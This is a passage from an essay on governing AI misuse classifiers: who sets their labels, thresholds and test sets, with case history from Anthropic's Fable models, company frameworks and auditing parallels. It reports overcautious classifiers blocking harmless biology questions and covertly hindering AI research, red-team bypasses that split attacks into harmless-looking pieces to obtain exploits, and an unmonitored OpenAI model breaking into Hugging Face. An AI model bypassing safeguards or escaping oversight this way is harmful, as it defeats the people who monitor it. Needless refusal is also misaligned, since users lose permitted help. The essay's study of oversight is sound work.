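| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 5% of sessions. But the detector blocked school biology more often than virology, so it did not separate dangerous questions from harmless ones very well.

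Users did complain. In launch week, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the newsletter Interconnects, described examples of the filters at work as "already proliferating online". The company responded fastest to a complaint about different safeguards, which covertly made Fable less useful for developing advanced AI models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company reversed course two days after launch. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. It then made the safeguards visible and sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Public anger clearly pushed the company toward disclosure, but nothing in its explanation indicates that it flagged fewer requests as a result.

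### June: pressure to flag more

On June 12 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

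Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported that many found the same vulnerabilities and that all of them could write the same demonstration. In its view, the method had only gotten through requests that were probably harmless and were blocked as a safety margin. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

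Fable 5 was earning nothing while it was off the market, and a stricter classifier was plausibly the quickest way to bring it back. The government's demand and Anthropic's commercial interest both favored more flags, so this case doesn't prove that Anthropic will accept more false positives for the sake of safety. Anthropic did not publish how far false positives rose.

Once Fable 5 was back on the market, the company did publish an unusually detailed account of where the line was supposed to be. Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

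- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifier should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, meaning work that serves attackers and defenders alike, such as developing exploits. The classifier should block this too, until the company can verify who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other available models can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow most of this but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
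- **Benign use**, such as debugging, where any block is probably a false positive.

With a list like this, an outsider can tell whether the classifier made a mistake or did what its owners intended. The list also shows that "false positive" can mean either a harmless request that the classifier blocked by mistake or one that it blocked by design. A company can quickly reduce the second kind by shrinking the margin, without improving the classifier.

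### August: 85% fewer biology fallbacks

On August 7 Anthropic announced the change that most resembles the relabeling problem. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called it "a rewrite, not a removal". Over several weeks, Anthropic's staff had rewritten the biology classifier's labeling rules to specify which benign uses were exempt. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked and now went to the newer Claude Opus 5.

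Anthropic's main result was that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. This figure doesn't show which flags disappeared. If 20 of every 1,000 old flags were real violations, the 150 that remain could include all 20 or none.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, described it instead as a reduction in flags on "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". Both descriptions could be roughly true if nearly all fallbacks came from elementary questions, which the exam test makes plausible. But in the September wording, Anthropic assumes that the removed flags were mistaken, which an outsider would want to check.

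### September and after: Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic's announcement begins by reporting that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives". It later explains that the 60% is the average drop in interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Under the list published after Fable 5's return, the classifier was supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. Some of the flags that disappeared may therefore have been correct under the old rules, but the summary counts them all as false positives. Anthropic can reply that the earlier standard depended on what other models could do, and that its own Opus 5 already allowed such searches. The 60% figure still combines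 a change in the definition of a violation with an improvement in the classifier.

The evidence on missed violations is much better for this cybersecurity change than for the biology update. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers flagged every harmful example in the company's own test. A test with a perfect score can't reveal small losses in detection, so the attacks by outside firms are more informative. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing usable as a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan extracted useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

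Trajectory Labs' results also dep ​end on who judges disputed cases, and here Anthropic both wrote the rules and decided whether its detector had failed under them. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed the individual requests in all 11. In one, the model had found and patched a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into harmless-looking pieces without revealing the goal, and four of those ended in a working exploit after a weaker model did the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have managed about as much unaided. Its reasoning is defensible, and publishing it lets others dispute it.

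Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for Fable 5.1, although it rated the new underlying model as more capable but still below its next risk tier. A missed violation may therefore help an attacker more than it would have in August, even if the classifier misses no more violations than before. Fable 5.2 followed in November, again with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the public version and a separate version for approved organizations.

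### Planned correction or commercial loosening?

The timing suggests that the August rewrite was a planned correction. Anthropic promised on launch day, before customers had complained, to narrow the classifiers, which it had set to block requests it knew were probably harmless. The exam test also points to a real defect, though 120 questions are limited evidence. The rewrite kept the most dangerous subjects blocked, which lost Anthropic business from professional biologists. A company that only wanted fewer flags might have unblocked those subjects to win that business back.

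The argument that commercial pressure played a part starts with the same launch. Anthropic chose a crude classifier because building a precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Once the product was on sale, every false flag reduced customers' goodwill. The Fable 5.1 announcement lists safeguards, along with price and data retention, among the subjects of customer feedback that the new version addresses. This establishes that customers wanted fewer flags and that the company responded, but no public evidence establishes that anyone marked a real violation as harmless to satisfy them.

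The two accounts are compatible, since impatient customers can lead a company to carry out a sensible plan faster or take it further. Based on the public record, the decision to narrow the biology classifier looks justified. It is still unclear whether the new boundary is in the right place, though fairly ordinary evidence would settle this. A promise to remove false positives doesn't show how many real violations the classifier will also stop catching.

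| Evidence | Would support a correction | Would support a loosening | Public record of the August update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-violation rates of both classifiers on the same cases | Rates about equal | New classifier misses more | "Still generally trigger"; no rates |
| Blind review of newly unflagged cases | Almost all harmless | Real violations, especially of one kind | No results |
| Old and new labeling rules | Exemptions for specific benign uses | A narrower definition of harm | A summary and a diagram |
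| The approver | Someone outside the shipping team with power to refuse | Someone judged on usage | Experts gave feedback; no named approver |
| Outside attacks on the new classifier | As hard to bypass as before | Easier to bypass | No results in the announcement |
| The goal set at the start | Fewer errors on known harmless questions | A flag rate to reach by a date | No stated goal |

Outside review could also have come through Anthropic's August risk report, its periodic assessment of catastrophic dangers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not done so. The report covered events only up to July 15, so a review would have come too early to judge the finished biology classifier.

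The closest thing to later evidence on missed misuse comes from a different detector. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after replying. The Anthropic team reported that since June the method had revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified, and that it had helped them improve their other classifiers. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, and the results cover misuse in general, so they don't show whether the August biology classifier misses more than the one it replaced.

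## Dividing the decisions between the two teams

Anthropic did not name the person who approved the new biology rules in its August announcement. An outsider would not have learned much from one name, because different people may write the labeling rules, choose the reviewers and set the threshold, and each can lower the flag rate without asking the others. A company that wants to separate duties has to assign each of these decisions.

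Two teams are also too few, because each has a reason to be biased. The shipping team gains from fewer flags, and the detector owners answer for missed violations. The division below therefore adds a risk officer, a senior manager who has no launch target and does not build the detector, and internal auditors, who check other departments' work and report to the board.

### Who proposes and who decides

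| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who must not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling rules | Detector owners, after comments from the shipping team and subject experts | Risk officer | Shipping team |
| Choice of reviewers, human or AI | Detector owners | Risk officer | Shipping team |
| Final label on a disputed flag | Whoever disputes the flag | Reviewers with no stake in the launch or in the detector's record | The person who raised the dispute, and that person's managers |
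| Retraining: which labels go in, and when | Detector owners | Head of the detector team | Shipping team |
| Threshold | Detector owners, with the shipping team's estimate of the cost to users | Risk officer | Either team alone |
| Frozen test set | Detector owners suggest cases | Internal auditors | Shipping team, and the engineers who train the detector |
| Where the detector runs and what a flag triggers | Shipping team | Risk officer | Shipping team |
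| Release of the policy | Shipping team | Chief executive, if the risk officer agrees | Shipping team |
| Reporting of flag rates | Detector owners | Risk officer | Shipping team |

The shipping team still advises on most of these decisions, but it no longer has the power to make them. It hears from the nurses and students whom the detector wrongly refused, and most of their complaints are valid. Without the team's input, the detector owners would lose their best source of information about false positives.

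The detector owners also lose some power, most visibly over the threshold. In the first example, the detector flags 90 of the 100 violations each day and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless exchanges. Suppose a lower threshold would catch five more violations but double the wrong flags. Each team would mostly see the effect it is responsible for. Lowering the threshold is probably worthwhile if the violations are requests for help with a pathogen, but probably not if they are rude jokes. Someone responsible for both missed violations and wrong flags should make that decision.

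The detector team controls retraining because it is technical and frequent, and a risk officer who had to approve every training run would soon approve them without reading them. The checks come before retraining, through the rules and the choice of reviewers, and afterward, through the frozen test set, which the company keeps unchanged and inaccessible to the shipping team.

Control of the test set matters because its labels determine whether the same detector outputs look like a loss or an improvement. In the earlier example, relabeling cut the detector's catch rate for one kind of violation, X, from 90% to 10%. Suppose the test set holds 300 cases of X. The old detector flags 270 of them and the new one flags 30. If the cases are still labeled "violation", the new detector catches 240 fewer violations, and nobody would approve it. If someone has changed the labels to match the narrower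 rules, those flags are all false positives, and the new detector looks like an improvement because it has 89% fewer of them.

Sometimes the rules do need to change, and the old labels on the students' questions are wrong. The auditors can then keep the original labels, add the new ones beside them and report both results. They will need to hire subject experts for the relabeling, since few auditors can judge a question about botulinum toxin. The engineers who train the detector shouldn't hold the set either, because they could tune the detector, perhaps unintentionally, until it did well on those particular cases.

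Another row covers changes like Uber's one-second delay, which altered what the car did after detection but not the detector's outputs. A company can also leave a detector switched off. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI has since made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. A team that has to cover the extra computing from its own budget will be tempted to think the monitoring is unnecessary.

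The risk officer's authority over a release would be a weak check without the assignments in the rows above. If the shipping team controlled the detector's threshold, it could show the officer a low flag rate for any policy it wanted to release.

Anthropic's description of its 85% figure changed between August and September. Wording can easily change like this when a number passes from the people who measured it to the people who announce a product, so the risk officer should approve a reported figure's definition along with the figure itself.

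### Where the detector owners sit

The last column of the table means little if the detector owners work for the head of the shipping team. Companies can place them inside that team, in a separate team under the same executive, or in a separate team that reports directly to the board. The differences are clearest in a dispute, so suppose that three weeks before a launch, the detector owners object to relabeling X as harmless.

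If the detector owners sit inside the shipping team, the head of that team settles any dispute, and the company judges that person on meeting the launch date. People outside the team may never learn that anyone objected. The arrangement also has advantages. The detector owners see the product's data every day, hear about a false positive within the hour and can fix it without a meeting. They would probably have soon fixed a false positive like Fable 5's blocking of a question about giraffes. For a new company with a dozen engineers, this may be the only practical arrangement, and then the checks have to come from outside the company.

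If the two teams are separate but report to the same executive, the dispute has to pass between their managers. It probably leaves a record, and someone senior hears both sides. The outcome then depends on what that executive is responsible for. A vice president of product has to meet the same launch date as the shipping team. A chief executive is responsible for disasters as well as revenue, but has little time. Managers who often escalate disputes also tend to get a reputation for it, so they may settle quietly instead.

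Any two teams in a company share a boss at some level, so being listed as separate teams on an organization chart shows very little about their independence. How high the shared boss sits and how the company judges that person's work are more informative.

A direct line to the board lets the head of the detector team bypass the boss both teams share. The board can act on a pattern, for example if the threshold has gone up before each of the last three launches, or if the shipping team has stopped sharing data. It can't settle the label on X, because it meets only a few times a year and its members know mostly what managers tell them. Even if no one uses the line, it may make executives more careful about overruling the detector owners, since they know the board may hear about it.

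When the two teams are separate, the shipping team may start to treat the detector owners as inspectors and stop telling them about planned changes. The owners will also hear fewer complaints from users, which worsens their tendency to flag too much. A company can avoid some of these problems by seating detector engineers with the shipping team while their manager, and their manager's manager, work elsewhere.

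Outsiders often can't tell which layout a company has. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that the leaders for these subjects all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now do the work. Their independence depends on who sets those teams' priorities and who Jain reports to, and OpenAI's reply did not cover either point.

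This comparison is based on reasoning about incentives, not measured results. It favors a separate team that can report directly to the board for detectors that guard against severe harm, where one missed violation can do more harm than years of irritating users. For a detector of spam or insults, a separate team under an executive with no launch target is probably enough. Whichever structure the company chooses, how freely the detector owners can object also depends on who appoints and pays them.

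### The three lines model

Banks faced a similar problem long before AI companies did. A loan officer gains from every loan, even a bad one. Banks therefore have a risk department that sets lending limits and internal auditors who later check a sample of loans against those limits. The Institute of Internal Auditors generalized this arrangement in its *Three Lines Model* (2020). Operators make the product and manage its everyday risks. Risk specialists advise the operators, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board instead of to management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) proposed that AI companies adopt an earlier form of the model, partly because it could expose risks that no one in the company was covering.

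The shipping team are clearly operators, but the detector owners are harder to classify. They set limits on someone else's product, as a bank's risk department does. They also run part of that product, because the detector scores every exchange and can fail like any other software. If a company counts them only as risk oversight, they are left to check their own detector.

The table avoids this problem by splitting the job. A team other than the one that ships the policy builds, trains and runs the detector, which counts as operating work. The risk officer, who is responsible for risk oversight, approves the rules, the reviewers and the threshold. Internal audit holds the test set and checks old labels. The Institute of Internal Auditors allows companies to blend operating and risk roles where they must, but insists that internal audit stay independent of management. A small AI company could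 follow the same priorities and let one person train the detector and set its threshold, as long as someone else checks the results.

The three lines model has a mixed reputation in banking, the industry that knows it best. In 2013 a UK parliamentary commission on banking standards, set up after a run of scandals, found that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and risk and audit staff had lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money. Formally dividing the roles evidently didn't prevent this, which is an argument for naming a decider for each decision, as in the table. A department that "oversees" a threshold may never have to approve or reject it.

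### What Anthropic publishes

The companies' published frameworks cover the release of new models in detail but barely address the other rows of the table. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8. Every three to six months, the company's experts draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and make the final decision on any deployment plans that depend on it.

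The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, learn of the decision promptly afterward. They must approve the report only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the nearest published equivalent of the risk officer in the table. The officer approves deployments, oversees resources, receives reports that staff have broken the policy and decides what the policy means. Staff can also report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. But the policy does not bar the officer from also running a product, and it does not list labels, thresholds or classifier rules among the officer's duties.

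Changes to safeguards follow a looser procedure. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices as the last risk report described them or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. The August rewrite of the biology rules came after the July cutoff for that month's risk report. Under this policy, the company could therefore wait to account for the rewrite until the following report, three to six months later. The company also decides for itself whether a change is noteworthy.

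The company sets a minimum standard for biological and chemical weapons by committing to classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". But "robust" in this field usually means hard to bypass, and a detector with a narrower definition of a violation can be just as hard to bypass within that definition. The commitment would therefore rule out a detector that is easier to bypass, but it is less clear that it would rule out relabeling X.

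The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any amendment to the Responsible Scaling Policy, even a reworded sentence, and the board must approve it after consulting the Trust. Rewording the classifier's constitution also requires approval, but the policy does not specify who gives it.

An older plan has the same gap. In October 2024, Anthropic described how it would regularly update its classifiers with data from monitoring, bug bounties and test attacks, and how it would quickly retrain and validate them after a new bypass, but it named no approver. Its security plans on the same page required authorization from several people before anyone could access the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a security team review before anyone changed its infrastructure. The plans were not binding, but they suggest that the company thought of separation of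 duties as protection against theft and did not extend it to labels.

Outside checks are limited. Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company reported a change to a detector without assessing whether the change was right. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that introduced risk reports, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

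### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group studies the evidence on a new model and judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It then recommends a course of action to the chief executive or a designate, who decides. The company's leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions.

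The advisory group is therefore weaker than the risk officer in the table, whose refusal would stop a release. OpenAI can argue that one person should weigh the benefits and risks together and be accountable for the result, and that the board's power to reverse the decision is a real check. But the board can use that power only if it learns of the decision, and it could easily miss a change to a threshold.

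The framework contains a rule that might cover detectors. OpenAI requires staff to authorize, document, test and approve all changes to "systems, applications, and infrastructure" before deploying them, and more than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. On a broad reading, a retrained detector counts as a system and needs approval. The rule appears among security controls meant to protect the company's models from intruders and disloyal insiders, next to a requirement for separation of duties in access to data. It doesn't specify who approves changes or exclude the shipping team.

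OpenAI also allows itself to require weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without similar protection. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Public acknowledgment is a good condition, but the company has no similar requirement for loosening a detector to reduce false positives.

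These rules may not last. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In late September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on these guidelines, several senior leaders, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the documentation, and each should be able to veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run should answer for the documentation and the response to any incident.

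Individual vetoes are a significant step, since the Safety Advisory Group has none. They apply to training runs, so they would affect a detector only indirectly. A head of safety could refuse a run that used a weakened detector as its penalty if the documentation disclosed the relabeling. IT之家 also reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, including generating data and grading. That would help a company find every label assigned by an AI reviewer that turned out to be unreliable.

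OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. The same month, OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. In the three lines model, the pilot is closest to internal audit, except that the auditors come from outside the company and examine only what the pilot covers.

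Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, once a model reaches one of the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, a corporate governance body must find its safety case adequate before general release. A safety case is a written argument that the company has reduced the model's risks to an acceptable level. The February 2025 version gave internal councils, including the company's AGI Safety Council, as examples of such bodies. The framework also allows the company to revise safeguards and the safety case after release, but it gives no separate procedure for making a safeguard more lenient.

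None of these documents specifies who may relabel a flagged case or who may approve a change to a detector's boundary. The companies may well have internal rules on both, and a public framework is an odd place to discuss individual labels. There is a stronger case for publicly specifying who approves boundary changes. When Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85%, it changed what the public could get from the model more than many new releases do, and a new release would have had a named approver.

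### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The governance criteria include whether a company has people who can challenge management, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees risk.

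The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. Copying competitors would therefore improve every framework but leave large gaps, because on many criteria no company had published anything good enough to copy.

These totals cover much besides independent oversight, such as whether a company sets numerical limits on the risk it will accept, so a score of 35% doesn't mean a company has a third of the oversight it needs. The ratings also assess companies' written policies, so a score can be better or worse than a company's actual practices would justify. Anthropic has since replaced its policy with the February 2026 rewrite and amended it several times, so its rating applies to a document no longer in force.

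### What the EU and California require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks signatories to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level of the company, and it describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

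| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

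This is the three lines model with a board above it. The rule that the monitoring executive must not also run research or products is the clearest separation of duties in any of the documents discussed here. But it might not protect a detector. Under the Code, owning a risk includes managing the measures that reduce it, such as a detector. A head of product could therefore approve the relabeling of X as part of owning the risk, while the chief risk officer monitored the process, and the company would still comply with the Code. To prevent that, a company would have to go beyond the Code and keep decisions about the boundary away from the product side.

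OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and Californian law. The framework makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code and has that company's board oversee severe risks for EU purposes. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for how OpenAI decides on deployments. As a public summary, it doesn't identify the executives who hold the other three responsibilities.

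California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets each company decide who holds which responsibility and sets no rule on who may change a detector. It requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they review their safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, how they use outside assessors, and what internal governance ensures these processes happen. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

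But SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it has published, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote into that framework that its shipping team may not approve a change to a detector's boundary, breaking the rule would violate state law. This could make such promises far more credible, but it also gives company lawyers a good reason to keep them out of the framework. The better-known documents may not be legally binding in the same way, since OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the law, and Anthropic notes that it handles the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

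## Choosing who appoints, pays and can dismiss the detector's owners

The head of a detector team may not use her power to refuse a change if the head of the shipping team sets her bonus, approves her budget and can replace her. Financial auditors have long faced the same problem, because they are paid by the companies whose accounts they check.

### What the auditing rules guard against

In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An Andersen partner who challenged Enron's accounts put both sums at risk. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, set out the detailed rules in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003).

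Managers who choose their own auditor can choose a lenient one and replace one who objects. The Act therefore makes a committee of the board responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management. Committee members can't take consulting fees from the company. The committee also decides how much money the audit needs, and the company has to provide it, so managers who can't fire the auditor can't cut its funding instead.

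Consulting contracts give managers another way to reward or punish an auditor, and can leave auditors checking their own work. The Act bars an audit firm from keeping a client's books, designing its financial computer systems or running its internal audit, among other services, and the committee must approve most other non-audit services in advance. The SEC added that a firm is not independent if an audit partner earns money for selling non-audit services to the client.

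To limit familiarity between auditors and clients, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it can each serve the same client for only five years in a row, although their firm can stay. Auditors may also hope for a job with the client, so a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. This waiting period would have made little difference at Enron, whose chief accounting officer had left Andersen about a decade earlier.

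Internal auditors are on the company's payroll, so they aren't independent of it. A direct reporting line to the board protects them. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that this line usually runs to the audit committee. An executive whose department comes out badly then can't keep the finding from the board. Detector owners are employees too, so their position is closer to an internal auditor's than to that of an external auditor like Arthur Andersen.

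### Rules for the detector owners

| Auditing rule | Threat it answers | Rule for detector owners |
|---|---|---|
| A board committee appoints and pays the auditor | Managers pick someone lenient or remove someone strict | The head of the detector team takes or loses the job only with a board committee's consent |
| The committee sets the audit's funding | Managers starve the audit | The committee sets a yearly budget for labeling and computing, and only it can cut that budget |
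| No consulting for the client, and no pay for selling it | The auditor has other income to lose, or checks its own work | No bonus tied to a launch, to revenue or to the flag rate, and no work on training the policy |
| Lead partners rotate | The auditor grows too close to the client | Reviewers move between products on a schedule |
| One-year wait before a finance job at the client | The auditor tries to please a future boss | One-year wait before joining a team whose policy the person has judged |
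| Internal audit reports to the board | Executives bury bad findings | The head of the detector team regularly meets the committee without executives present |

A board can make these decisions even if it meets only a few times a year.

If an executive needs the committee's consent only to dismiss the head of the detector team, the executive can easily get around the rule by moving the team's best engineers elsewhere, cutting the head's pay or merging the team into another. Those steps should also require the committee's consent. This requirement should not protect a head who does the job badly, so the committee has to be willing to remove one.

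Shares are harder to deal with than bonuses. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and a successful launch makes everyone's shares worth more, including the detector owners'. Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, but an AI company that applied this rule to its engineers would struggle to hire them. It could pay detector owners more in cash, or make them wait several years before selling their shares, so that they would also lose money if a disaster followed the launch. One relabeling decision rarely moves the share price, so shares probably distort a given decision less than a bonus for launching on time would.

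Independence rules can also be too broad. In 2020 the SEC refocused its rules on relationships more likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity. One of the problems it cited with the old rules involved an audit partner who was still repaying student loans from before she joined her firm. A company that kept its detector engineers from talking to the shipping team would make a similar mistake.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

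The best evidence that such rules change what checkers report comes from a two-year randomized experiment at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to have an auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the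 study. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half under new rules, which changed four things:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
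- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay, in the second year only.** The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

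Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the figure in the back-checks was 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5 in every 100. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the back-checks found. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. Better auditors replacing worse ones therefore can't explain the whole change. The researchers also compared these firms' readings with back-checks and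 found less false reporting under the new rules, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, gives this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. In the paper, the drop came mostly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also widened the difference between the two groups. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

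Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator penalized plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. Plants responded to honest reports when the regulator was likely to act on them. Likewise, honest detector owners make a policy safer only if someone is willing to delay a release because of what they report.

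### What the experiment can't separate

All the changes came as one package, and the sample was too small to test each part alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor can take the higher pay and measure nothing. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

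The evidence on individual parts is tentative. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if they had recently had a back-check at one. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else may have caused the differences.

A company that adopts one piece, such as a board-approved budget, therefore can't cite Gujarat as evidence that this piece works. Gujarat has adopted only part of the package. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, a funder of the experiment, the regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. Four years later it still had no on-site back-checks. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the feasible suggestions.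 3ie's possible reasons are limited staff and money, and the influence of existing auditors.

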